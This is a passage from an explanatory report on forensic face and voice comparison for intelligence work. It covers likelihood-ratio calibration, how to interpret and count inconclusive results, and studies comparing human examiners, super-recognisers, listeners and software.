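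The paper rejects any pass mark for the Cllr stricter than 1. A well-calibrated system given poor recordings will mostly produce likelihood ratios close to 1, and such weak evidence can still add to a case when other evidence supports the same conclusion.

They also recommend checking the final ratio against the range seen in testing. If the tests produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, and the case produces 10,000, somebody has probably made a mistake. For example, the test recordings may have come from the wrong population. An analyst could use this check without understanding the software.

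The one remaining subjective decision is whether the test recordings are similar enough to those in the case. Comparing their background noise, length, frequency range and traces of compression can help. Morrison and colleagues accept this judgement because it comes early, which leaves less room for bias than a subjective judgement about the speaker's identity.

The consensus covers only evidence for court and expressly excludes investigative uses. Intelligence agencies would be using it outside its intended scope, but the main reasons behind it, such as the effect of mismatched recordings on the ratios, also apply to their work.

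Some practitioners who compare voices by careful listening and acoustic measurement object to a single standard. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* answers a later article by Morrison, which it interprets as allowing only one acceptable way to show that a method is valid. It argues that Morrison's position goes further than the consensus, and proposes testing the competence of the human expert instead. Competence tests are reasonable evidence about an examiner, but an agency would still need to know how that examiner performs on recordings like the one in question.

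### Calibrating face scores

Calibration is less established for faces than for voices. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* compares three methods, one of which accounts for typicality, and reports that they had not previously been tested on faces.

Ribeiro, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the evidential value of low-quality face images with aggregation*, borrowed the approach used for voices, scoring face embeddings with PLDA and calibrating the scores by logistic regression. In one test, they compared good reference photographs of 130 people with surveillance camera pictures taken at three distances. They also tried averaging the embeddings of several pictures of the same person before the comparison.

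| Distance from camera | Cllr, one picture at a time | Cllr, averaged embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 metres | 0.545 | 0.327 |
| 2.6 metres | 0.143 | 0.069 |
| 1.0 metre | 0.043 | 0.081 |

Single pictures taken from 4.2 metres gave much weaker evidence than those taken closer up. Averaging helped at the two longer distances but not at one metre.

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared 15 surveillance pictures of one man with his reference photograph. Twelve of the 15 gave ratios below 1, wrongly supporting a different person, and the worst was about 1/130. Averaging the five pictures from each distance gave ratios of about 3 at the longest distance, 74 at the middle one and 1,800 at the shortest, all correctly supporting the same person. An analyst with a video should therefore not rely on a single frame. This man was apparently an unusually difficult subject, though, since the system did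 well on most people at one metre.

Multiplying the ratios from several frames would be wrong because pictures of one person from one camera are not independent. Averaging the embeddings avoids this problem by producing a single ratio. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that their data included only a few frames per person and don't fully represent real cases.

### When suitable recordings are scarce

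The main objection to this approach is that an agency may lack the recordings it requires. The agency may have one intercepted call in a rare dialect over a bad radio link, and no collection of known speakers recorded in the same way. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because it needs such recordings too. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) makes this point about comparing written texts, where the same measure is standard.

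Agencies can partly address this problem by testing systems before a case arises. Morrison and colleagues allow practitioners to test a system under conditions they expect to meet and to use the results in later cases that are similar enough. For example, an agency that often intercepts calls on one network could record volunteers over that network. It can do less to prepare for a dialect whose speakers it cannot reach.

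If only a little suitable data exists, the agency can report how uncertain its likelihood ratio is. Morrison and Enzinger, in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, argue that practitioners should measure and report how precise their ratio is. Morrison and Poh give the example of a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 10,000, which a cautious practitioner might report as "at least 100". Some statisticians reject such intervals because, in their view, the ratio expresses a state of belief and has no true value to estimate.

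Morrison and Poh suggest shrinking the ratio towards 1 as a compromise that both camps could accept, and test three ways of doing it. The first starts with very broad assumptions about how scores vary, which only a lot of data can narrow. The second caps the ratio at the point where one more misleading result would make the system worse than one that always gives a ratio of 1. The third adds a few imaginary data points to the logistic regression, which flattens the line. All three shrink the ratio less as the amount of real data grows. Ribeiro and colleagues used the third method for their face scores because small data sets are common in casework.

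Shrinking a ratio protects against having too few recordings, but it does not correct for recordings that are unlike those in the case. A thousand pairs of clear studio recordings can produce a precise ratio that is badly wrong for a shouted radio message. In that situation, stopping, as the consensus advises, is safer than any correction.

When the data can't support a number, Yang and colleagues accept a verbal scale if the examiner explains the reasoning, evidence and uncertainty. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023) describes scales for faces that use words such as weak, medium and strong for ranges of likelihood ratios. The words should describe the strength of the evidence, not the conclusion. An analyst can combine "the recording gives moderate support for his being the speaker" with a prior, but "he is probably the speaker" already includes one. Some official scales include conclusions.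 According to Yang and colleagues, a Chinese police standard for voice comparison includes "towards identification as the same speaker". An analyst who receives such a conclusion should ask what other information the examiner had, because combining it with a prior based on the same information would count that information twice.

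## What an inconclusive result means

Forensic examiners call a comparison inconclusive when it ends with neither a match nor a non-match. The US Department of Justice tells fingerprint examiners to use the term when the prints show too little clear detail to identify or exclude a person, as Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021) explain in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*. In intelligence work, a comparison can be inconclusive for several reasons. Some call for a better recording, some for a test of the software and some for another kind of evidence, so the analyst first has to find out which reason applies.

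### Why a comparison can end without an answer

The recording may be too poor to compare because the software finds no usable face or the speech is too faint to measure. *How to make better forensic decisions* separates "unsuitable" samples, which contain too little information to measure, from inconclusive ones, where the examiner can compare the features but can't decide confidently. An unusable picture is normally no evidence either way about who is in it. The analyst should look for another frame, a longer clip or the original file.

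In other cases the software does produce a score, but it falls between the lower threshold for declaring a non-match and the upper threshold for declaring a match. A score just under the upper threshold may still favour the named man quite strongly, though not strongly enough for the system to declare a match. The analyst should ask for the score itself and, if the agency has calibrated the system, convert it into a likelihood ratio.

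A likelihood ratio near 1 means the comparison worked but the evidence fits the named man and the alternatives about equally well. This can happen even with a clear recording if the main alternative is his brother. The analyst then needs a new recording or another kind of evidence, such as where each brother was that day.

The most deceptive case is a recording unlike any the agency has tested its system on. The software may return a high score, but nobody knows how often it scores two different people that highly in those conditions. *Person Authentication by Voice* (Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues, 2003), a warning from speech scientists, lists what a voice system usually needs: an undisguised speaker, known recording conditions, and reference speech and thresholds from similar conditions. Software has improved greatly since then, but covert recordings still often fail to meet several of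 these requirements. The software may not flag the problem, so the analyst has to call the result inconclusive, then ask for a test on known people recorded in a similar way. If that is impossible, the report should say that the agency could not make a valid comparison.

Two systems may disagree, as specialists did over the 2002 tape attributed to Osama bin Laden. If one system reports a match and the other is inconclusive, the disagreement may only reflect different thresholds or different copies of the file. If both systems analysed the same files and their results still point in opposite directions, at least one result is misleading. Choosing the result that fits the other intelligence would count that intelligence twice. The analyst should instead find out which system does better on test recordings like this one, and report both results if nobody knows.

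### Two thresholds instead of one

Engineers call the use of two thresholds a reject option, because the system can return no decision. The invented figures below show how 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,000 different-person pairs might score.

| Similarity score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 10 | 700 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 60 | 240 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 230 | 55 |
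| Above 0.7 | 700 | 5 |

With a single threshold at 0.5, the system classifies all 2,000 pairs and gets 130 wrong, or 6.5 per cent. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, it gets only 15 wrong out of the 1,415 pairs it classifies, or about 1 per cent, but the other 585 pairs, or 29 per cent of the total, are inconclusive.

The system has set aside the hard pairs without becoming any better at telling people apart. If it had to decide those pairs at a threshold of 0.5, it would get nearly one in five wrong. *How to make better forensic decisions* describes the same effect in a simulated examiner, whose error rate more than doubles once the undecided comparisons count. This effect also helps explain how FBI voice examiners, who reached a decision in only about a third of their comparisons, could report error rates below 1 per cent.

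The undecided group contains 290 same-person pairs and 295 different-person pairs, so the label "inconclusive" by itself has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. An analyst who receives only the label loses the information in the scores. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 has a likelihood ratio of 230/55, or about 4, and one between 0.3 and 0.5 has a ratio of 60/240, or 0.25.

### How wide the undecided zone should be

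The best width depends on what each mistake costs and what it costs to wait. Let p be the probability, after all the evidence, that the person is the named man. Let F be the cost of wrongly naming him, M the cost of wrongly ruling him out and D the cost of leaving the case open. The expected costs are:

naming him = (1 − p) × F

ruling him out = p × M

leaving the case open = D

Naming him does less expected harm than waiting if p is above 1 − D/F, and ruling him out does less than waiting if p is below D/M. Between those values, waiting does the least expected harm. The table assumes that the harm of wrongly naming him (F) is 100 and the harm of wrongly ruling him out (M) is 20 on the same scale.

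| Cost of leaving the case open | Rule him out below | Name him above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 5 | 25% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 90% |
| 17 or more | 83% | 83% |

When waiting does little harm, the analyst should leave most doubtful cases open. As the harm from waiting grows, perhaps because the target is about to cross a border, the undecided range narrows from both ends. When that harm reaches about 17, the range disappears and the analyst must either name the man or rule him out.

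In the earlier example of an intercepted call from one of 100 men in a compound, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gave a 91 per cent probability that the caller was the commander. The case should stay open if the loss from waiting is 1 or 5, but naming him is the better choice if the loss is 10, even though the recording and the software are the same.

These limits apply to the final probability, which includes the prior, so no fixed pair of score thresholds suits every case. Suppose waiting carries a loss of 1. If the prior is 50 per cent, likelihood ratios between 1/19 and 99 are inconclusive. If the prior is 1 in 100, the inconclusive range runs from about 5 to about 9,800. A ratio of 1,000 would therefore be conclusive in the first case but not in the second.

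Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use a simpler version of this reasoning in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* They give a correct conclusion a value of 1 and a false one a value of 0. To find the value of an inconclusive result, they ask the decision maker to compare it with a gamble that produces either a correct identification or a false one. If the decision maker would accept the gamble only when the risk of a false identification is 1 per cent or less, the inconclusive result has a value of 0.99. The decision maker should then identify only if the probability that both samples come from the same person is above 99 per cent, and exclude only if it is below 1 per cent.

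The argument is a reply to critics who regard inconclusive results as a failure to do the job. Abolishing them would make sense only to somebody who values them below 0.5, and who would therefore accept a more than even chance of a false identification instead of an inconclusive result. Biedermann and colleagues find it hard to imagine a criminal case in which that would be defensible. At the other extreme, somebody who will accept no risk of a false identification should always report "inconclusive", so there is no point in making the comparison.

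Their version treats both kinds of error as equally bad and gives an inconclusive result the same value whether or not the person is the target. In intelligence work, leaving a case open may do far more harm if he is the target and an attack is near, so their defence of inconclusive results is weaker when time is short. They also note that weighing these harms is outside a forensic scientist's expertise. The people responsible for an agency's operation should decide how serious each harm would be before anybody sees the score.

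### An inconclusive result as evidence

An inconclusive result can be weak evidence, because it may be more common when the two samples come from different people than when they come from the same person, or the reverse. Suppose a system is undecided in 30 per cent of same-person comparisons and 45 per cent of different-person comparisons. The likelihood ratio of an inconclusive result is then 30/45, or about 0.67. If the analyst previously thought it 50 per cent likely that the speaker was the named man, the probability falls to 40 per cent; from 80 per cent, it falls to 73 per cent.

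The effect of an inconclusive result can be much larger. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) asked 228 firearm examiners to judge whether the same gun had fired two cartridge cases. The examiners were undecided in 6.5 per cent of same-gun comparisons and 35.9 per cent of different-gun comparisons, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.18. An inconclusive result would therefore reduce an even chance that the same gun fired both cases to about 15 per cent.

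The ratio also depended on the gun. It was about 0.31 for a Beretta, which typically leaves fewer marks, and 0.018 for a HiPoint, which leaves many. Examiners had so many marks to compare on two cartridge cases from the same HiPoint that they rarely failed to reach a decision, so an inconclusive result was strong evidence of different guns. Something similar may be true of faces. If a system usually matches clear portraits of the same person, an undecided result on two clear portraits should count against a match more than the same result on blurred footage.

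Fingerprints show the opposite pattern. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) reanalyses two large tests in which researchers, but not examiners, knew the right answers. Fingerprint examiners gave no definite answer for 63 per cent of same-finger pairs and 29 per cent of different-finger pairs, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. For bullets, the figures were 22 per cent of same-gun pairs and 66 per cent of different-gun pairs, a ratio of 0.33. The figures for both tests include samples that examiners considered unsuitable.

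Part of the difference may come from the rules examiners follow. The FBI does not let its examiners exclude a gun based on fine marks alone unless they have access to a gun of the same make and model. The bullet study left out FBI examiners, but other laboratories may have the same policy, in which case examiners in the study would report "inconclusive" for many bullets they thought came from different guns. Guyll and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to see enough agreement for an identification than enough disagreement for an exclusion.

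These results come from people comparing fingerprints and fired ammunition, so an agency cannot apply the ratios to face or voice software. It has to count how often its own system returns an inconclusive result on same-person and different-person pairs like those in the case. Changing either threshold changes the ratio. In the invented table of scores, raising the lower threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the likelihood ratio of an inconclusive result from about 1 to about 4. An analyst who has already used the ratio for the exact score should not also use one for the "inconclusive" label, since both come from the same comparison.

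### Two ways to misread it

In the example with a likelihood ratio of 0.67, an inconclusive result lowers the probability of a match from 80 to 73 per cent. That is a reason for slightly more doubt, but far from enough to rule the man out. The system is undecided in 30 per cent of comparisons that really do involve the same person, so an agency that treated every inconclusive result as "no match" would miss all of those people, in addition to any the system wrongly rejected.

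The opposite mistake is to carry on with the favourite candidate because the software "did not exclude him". Suppose the unit needs a probability of 95 per cent before it acts and the other intelligence supports only 80 per cent. The analyst requests a voice comparison to close the gap, but the result is inconclusive. The probability is now 73 per cent, or still 80 per cent if the likelihood ratio is 1, so the gap is no smaller. The software might also have failed to exclude several other men if the analyst had compared their voices.

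If the earlier evidence was strong enough to justify acting, an inconclusive result with a likelihood ratio near 1 does not change that. The report should then base the identification on the earlier evidence and say that the comparison added no support. Several inconclusive results from the same recording should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

### Whether inconclusive results count as errors

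Forensic scientists disagree about how to include inconclusive results in error rates. Suppose an examiner makes 100 comparisons, of which 60 are right, 5 are wrong and 35 are inconclusive.

| Treatment of the 35 inconclusive results | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Include them in the total, but not as errors | 5/100 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 5/65 | 7.7% |
| Count them as errors | 40/100 | 40% |

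All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The examiner gave a wrong answer in 5 per cent of the comparisons they accepted. Wrong answers made up 7.7 per cent of the definite answers, and 40 per cent of the accepted comparisons did not produce a right answer.

The choice of rule matters just as much with real data. For prints from different fingers, Luby and Kadane calculate error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 21 per cent under the three rules. For bullets from different guns, among examiners who were willing to exclude on fine marks, the rates are 0.8, 1.8 and 58 per cent. The published studies used the first rule, which gave the lowest rates.

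Researchers have disagreed about how to count inconclusive results in a study of handwriting examiners. The examiners wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, and the study's researchers reported a false positive rate of 3.1 per cent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this in effect counted inconclusive results as correct. Leaving them out raised the rate to 3.6 per cent. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that they had not counted inconclusive results as correct when calculating how often examiners were right, and that they had also reported the false positive rate without them.

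*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2021) reviewed firearm studies and found that inconclusive rates differed starkly between regions with different training and reporting norms. In some regions, examiners were undecided notably more often about items from different guns. CSAFE, the American forensic statistics centre behind the work, says that the usual method makes error rates misleadingly low. Hofmann and colleagues also examined treating an inconclusive result as an exclusion. That would suit an agency that stops investigating candidates after an inconclusive result, because in practice it would miss the right man whenever a comparison with him was inconclusive.

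Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich made the best-known case for counting some inconclusive results as errors in a 2020 paper that Biedermann and Kotsoglou quote at length. If inconclusive results never count as errors, an examiner can get a perfect score by never deciding anything. Examiners may also be more cautious in tests than in real cases, which would make the error rates presented to courts too low. And an examiner who reports an inconclusive result when the evidence is good enough to decide can deprive a court of proof of guilt or innocence.

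Dror and Scurich proposed that a panel of experts, or a majority of the examiners in the study, should decide which samples contain enough information for a conclusion. An inconclusive answer on one of those samples would then count as an error.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou accept that examiners can misuse the category, but they reject this remedy. They argue that an error is a statement that conflicts with the facts, and an undecided examiner has made no statement about who left the print. The panel's opinion would also replace the known truth as the standard. Weller and Morris (2020) had already argued, in a commentary on Dror and Scurich's paper, that this could produce absurd results. An examiner who correctly identified a print would be counted as wrong if the majority thought it should be inconclusive. Dror and Scurich replied that the issue was whether the examiner's answer was justified,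 not whether it happened to be true.

Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler also opposed scoring inconclusive results as correct or incorrect. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) summarises their view that such a result is a statement about insufficient evidence, so there is no true answer to compare it with. Counting it as an error would assume that the examiner should have said something else. Luby and Kadane report that Arkes and Koehler nevertheless suggested trusting an examiner's inconclusive results less if that examiner gives them almost every time.

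Swofford and colleagues separate two questions that the dispute often mixes together. The first is whether the examiner followed the method. If the method sets criteria for a decision and the sample meets them, an inconclusive result is inappropriate, even though it is not false. The second is how well the method distinguishes same-source from different-source pairs, which requires the rate of every possible answer for both kinds of pair. They give two hypothetical methods:

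| Method and type of pair | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| First method, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Second method, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Second method, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods make errors in 1 per cent of same-source pairs and 1 per cent of different-source pairs. But an inconclusive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 with the first method and 4 with the second, a 16-fold difference that the error rates don't reflect.

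Luby and Kadane try to work out whether the examiners or the samples cause the inconclusive results. They compare how much the rate varies between examiners with how much it varies between samples:

examiners' share = variation between examiners / (variation between examiners + variation between samples)

The examiners' share of inconclusive results is 0 per cent if everybody is undecided about the same few samples, and 100 per cent if a few examiners are undecided about everything. After adjusting for examiners having seen different samples, the share was 7 per cent for prints from the same finger and 20 per cent for prints from different fingers. Among examiners willing to exclude on fine marks, it was 37 per cent for bullets from the same gun and 87 per cent for bullets from different guns. In *‘Inconclusives’* (2026), Biedermann welcomes the analysis but objects to treating the examiners'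 share as potential errors. He argues that "inconclusive" describes what an examiner says, while a sample can only be easy or hard to judge.

An agency can use the idea without settling that argument. If several analysts independently fail to reach a decision on a recording, getting a better recording is probably the priority. If only one fails, the agency should look at that analyst's training or caution.

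Some researchers would remove the inconclusive category. *How to make better forensic decisions* proposes requiring examiners to choose between identification and exclusion every time and to state their confidence on an eight-point scale. Tests on samples of known origin would then show how often each examiner is right at each level of confidence, but those accuracy rates may not hold for samples of poorer quality than the test samples. Biedermann prefers reporting the strength of the evidence on a continuous scale, which calibrated face and voice software can already do.

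Biedermann and Kotsoglou have the better argument about what counts as an error, but Dror and Scurich are right that a low error rate can hide many undecided cases. Publishing the full table of results addresses both concerns. When a vendor advertises an error rate of 5 per cent, an agency should ask how many same-person and different-person pairs produced a match, a non-match or an inconclusive result, including recordings the software could not process. The agency could then calculate any of the error rates and the likelihood ratio of an inconclusive result.

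## How accurate human experts are

When software gives no clear answer, an agency usually turns to a person. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, ordinary people get 10 to 30 per cent of comparisons between two photographs of strangers' faces wrong, depending on the test, although a few hardly ever err and others barely beat chance. Professional facial examiners do much better on average, but some score no higher than a typical student. Untrained listeners judge voices badly, and researchers have tested few voice experts against software.

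### The 2018 test of face specialists

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, had 184 people and four algorithms judge whether each of the same 20 pairs of photographs showed one person or two. The people came from five groups. Facial examiners compare faces slowly and write reports that courts can use. Facial reviewers are trained in quicker, less rigorous comparisons, often to produce leads for the police. Super-recognisers have unusual natural ability and, in this test, had no forensic training. The study also included fingerprint examiners, to test whether forensic training of any kind helps, and students, to represent the general public.

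The photographs came from one university and one academic year, and the faces looked roughly towards the camera. The researchers picked pairs that had confused students and 2006 algorithms, including some that those algorithms had always got wrong. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. The students finished in one sitting, while everyone else had three months and could use their own tools.

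Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the researchers used the ratings to calculate an AUC. An AUC is the chance that a participant rates a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair, with ties counting as half. The test allowed 96 such comparisons (12 × 8), so an AUC of 0.93 means the participant put about seven in the wrong order.

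| Group | People | Median AUC | Members who beat 95% of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

The differences between the three groups of face specialists were small enough to be due to chance, so the test does not show that examiners are better than super-recognisers. Scores varied widely within each group. At least one member of every specialist group scored below the median student, and at least one member of every group except the students had a perfect score. An agency therefore learns more about its examiner's accuracy from testing the examiner than from knowing the examiner's profession.

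Facial examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the top "same person" rating to 0.9 per cent of pairs showing different people, and the top "different people" rating to 1.8 per cent of pairs showing the same person.

Averaging several people's ratings improved accuracy. The median AUC reached 1.0 with four examiners or three super-recognisers, but ten students together reached only 0.88, less than one typical examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's also gave a median of 1.0, better than two examiners together. Adding the weakest algorithm did not improve an examiner's score. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit depends on the partners being similarly accurate. A score of 1.0 here means only that the combination ranked 20 pairs correctly, and it would probably have made some mistakes on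 a few thousand.

The four algorithms improved quickly. The 2015 algorithm scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the 2016 one scored 0.76. The two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96. The better of these scored higher than 73 per cent of the face specialists and lower than 35 per cent of the examiners.

### Where algorithms stand now

Those scores are out of date. In NIST's autumn 2026 tests, the best algorithm wrongly rejected about one in 500 pairs of mugshots of the same person. Nobody could measure a human error rate that low, because examiners need hours to compare 20 pairs.

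A more recent direct comparison also favours the machines. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification* (Noyes, Moreton and colleagues, 2025) tested examiners, professional teams and members of the public on 20 pairs of faces, with one face in each pair wearing a real mask.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 professional teams | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% | 0.95 |
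| 61 facial examiners | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 0.88 |
| 84 members of the public | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% | 0.65 |

Three of the six algorithms the researchers tested perfectly separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The other three, all from 2019 or earlier, had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.97. None had been designed for masks. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because the researchers chose the pairs that people had found hardest in a trial run. AUC also doesn't depend on any one threshold for declaring a match, so a perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm would have given the right answers at the developer's usual threshold.

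The masks were real. *Face masks and fake masks* (2024) reports that both people and algorithms do worse with real masks than with digitally added ones, so NIST's 2020 test, which used digital masks, may have been too easy.

Good current software is probably more accurate than most individual examiners on reasonably clear photographs taken from the front. These studies don't show whether software or examiners are more accurate on covert footage taken from above or far away. Examiners could also have an advantage with a sharp picture, because they can see details that the software loses.

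### How examiners and super-recognisers work

Examiners follow a written procedure. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* lists its four stages as analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. An examiner first decides what the image is good enough to show, then compares the ears, nose, hairline and other features one at a time, weighs the similarities and differences, and has a colleague check the result.

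Super-recognisers work much faster. In an eye-tracking study of 37 super-recognisers and 68 people of average ability, UNSW (2025) reports that the super-recognisers naturally looked at the parts of a face that best distinguish one person from another.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) found in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* that when people saw a pair of faces for only two seconds, super-recognisers were accurate but examiners did no better than students. Examiners did better than students only when they had 30 seconds. An agency that asks examiners for an instant opinion therefore loses most of the benefit of their training.

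Towler and colleagues also used a yearly proficiency test for European forensic institutes, with 20 difficult pairs. The 16 examiners had an average AUC of 0.91, the 37 super-recognisers 0.88, ten neural networks 0.88 and 106 novices 0.76. The examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the test and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. Nineteen laboratories that submitted joint answers did best, at 0.97. Averaging two or three experts' separate answers was about as accurate, so the laboratories' advantage may come simply from using more than one person.

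The groups differed most in their caution. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 9.1 per cent of comparisons and super-recognisers in 0.3 per cent. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, an error Towler and colleagues did not find among the examiners. In the 2018 test, super-recognisers made that error with confidence about as rarely as examiners did, but more often confidently judged images of one person to show two different people. The direction of the errors may depend on the test, but super-recognisers expressed too much confidence in both.

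Examiners also agreed with one another more often than super-recognisers did. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2018 answers and found an average agreement of 0.48 between two examiners and 0.26 between two super-recognisers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Within each group, people who gave more confident ratings still tended to be more accurate.

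Analysts often have to review a list of candidates from a face search, which is harder than judging random pairs because the software picks strangers who resemble the target. *Selecting police super-recognisers* used tests that reproduce this difficulty to compare police officers with examiners. On a candidate-list task modelled on the work of passport staff, Towler and colleagues' seven super-recognisers were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for examiners and 46 per cent for students in earlier research. The super-recognisers and examiners therefore got 24 to 31 per cent of the decisions wrong, so a trained reviewer can still make many errors when checking search results.

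Towler and colleagues suggest using super-recognisers to search crowds and screen candidate lists, where speed matters and somebody can check a false match later. They would leave decisions with permanent consequences to examiners. In intelligence work, a super-recogniser would therefore take the first look, and an examiner or a team would judge the match before a strike. The agency should also ask how a super-recogniser was identified, because Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) found in *When two fields collide* that researchers define the term inconsistently. Towler and colleagues screened 1,600 people with three tests to recruit 24 of their super-recognisers.

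### Why years in the job are not enough

A 2014 study by David White and others, cited by Noyes and colleagues, found no correlation between passport officers' experience and their accuracy at matching faces. Towler and colleagues report that passport officers and several other professional groups have error rates similar to those of the public.

A likely reason is that people in these jobs rarely learn when they are wrong. A passport officer who accepts an impostor usually never finds out, so they can do the job for another year without learning from the mistake. Intelligence analysts face the same problem.

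Facial examiners receive up to several years of training in a defined method, which passport officers generally do not. White's research also found that when examiners couldn't follow their normal procedure, they had only a limited advantage over untrained people, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from the method. But some examiners may have had a talent for faces before they started, and because people weren't randomly assigned to the job, the tests can't separate that talent from the effect of training.

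Police experience alone doesn't seem to make people more cautious about declaring a match. In Towler and colleagues' test, super-recognisers from a police unit were more inclined to answer "same person" than those from the general public. A senior analyst's long service is therefore weak evidence that the analyst can match strangers' faces, and a record of checked answers would be much stronger evidence.

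### Comparing unfamiliar voices

Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, tested whether a judge could do as well as software just by listening. They took the recording conditions from a real case. In each pair of recordings, one imitated a landline call with people talking in the background, and the other imitated a police interview in a noisy, echoing room. Listeners heard about 15 seconds of each and could replay them as often as they liked. For each of 61 pairs, they estimated how many times more likely the voices' properties were if both recordings were of the same man than if they were of different men, or the reverse.

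The software had a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) of 0.42. All 169 listeners did worse, and the best scored 0.51. A score of 1 or more means the answers gave no useful information.

| Listeners | Number | Scored 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Australian, familiar with the accent | 53 | 57% |
| North American, familiar with the language | 61 | 54% |
| Spanish-speaking | 55 | 75% |

Familiarity with the language and accent helped listeners, so an analyst who doesn't speak the target's language has even less reason to trust a personal impression of the voice. Familiarity also made listeners overconfident, as most Australian listeners overestimated how many pairs they would get right. The participants were paid volunteers working online, and some probably took less care than a judge or analyst would. Basu and colleagues argue that the best of them were both careful and talented, and even they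 did not match the software. Other listeners who could see the software's likelihood ratios did better, but none had a lower Cllr than the software alone.

More than 90 per cent of the listeners leaned further towards "different speakers" than the software did. A follow-up with clean recordings showed that the poor sound was not the cause. Other biases depend on who is speaking. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* (2025), listeners were more inclined to answer "same" for two young voices or two women's voices.

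Groups do better than individuals. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) had 23 groups of five to 12 people discuss 12 of the pairs and agree on an answer. The agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the members' answers before the discussion. Five groups also beat the software, but the selection included an unusually large share of pairs on which the software was weak, which raised its Cllr to 0.60 and made it easier to beat.

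These listeners were all untrained. A phonetic expert listens for distinctive speech habits, measures acoustic properties such as pitch, and considers how the recording conditions might have affected them. This is still the most common method in forensic casework, according to *From understanding to justifying* (2024).

The evidence on such experts is thin and old. Basu and colleagues cite two analyses connected with NIST's 2010 and 2012 tests of human listeners. In one, forensic practitioners made as many errors as an automatic system, and in the other they made fewer. But most participants in the 2010 round judged only 15 pairs, and NIST had picked different-speaker pairs that earlier software had wrongly matched, which made the software look worse. Developers have since replaced the technology with more accurate methods. These results therefore don't show that a modern expert can equal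 modern software, though one might.

People may do better than software on very short recordings. Bali and colleagues describe an experiment with clear sentences of less than two seconds, in which the combined and calibrated answers of many listeners had a Cllr of 0.425, compared with 0.737 for an older type of software. Newer systems are better with short clips but still make many errors on a second or two of speech, so it is worth having several people listen to such a recording independently.

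### The analyst who knows the face or voice

All the tests above asked people to compare strangers. A veteran analyst who has watched one commander for 15 years is recognising a known person, which people do far better. Basu and colleagues state that their results don't cover this kind of recognition.

In a 1999 experiment with poor security video, the psychologist Mike Burton and his colleagues found that people who knew the targets personally identified them very well, while strangers, including police officers with experience of forensic identification, did very badly. Recognition fell sharply when the researchers hid the targets' heads, so the viewers had relied mainly on the faces despite the poor picture.

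*The processing of intimately familiar and unfamiliar voices* cites earlier work showing that listeners identify familiar speakers with high accuracy. In its own recordings, brain activity differed between voices that people heard often and voices they heard only occasionally.

Familiarity probably helps because the listener has learned how one person's speech varies. An analyst who has heard a commander tired, angry, joking and reading from a script knows which changes are normal for him. Recognition software may have only a few speeches to compare, and it makes many more errors when the speaker's emotional state changes. The analyst may also notice a favourite phrase or an odd way of pausing that the software doesn't measure. This familiarity is the strongest argument for listening to a senior analyst who disagrees with the software's result.

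How accurately an analyst recognises someone depends first on how well the analyst knows that person. Courts have no agreed standard for how familiar a witness must be with a voice. In one Canadian robbery case, *R. v Roberts* (2016), the judge accepted a witness as familiar with a voice after a brief conversation earlier the same evening. Many intelligence analysts have never met their targets and know them only from broadcasts. They may easily recognise a target's public speaking voice but have never heard him whisper to his family.

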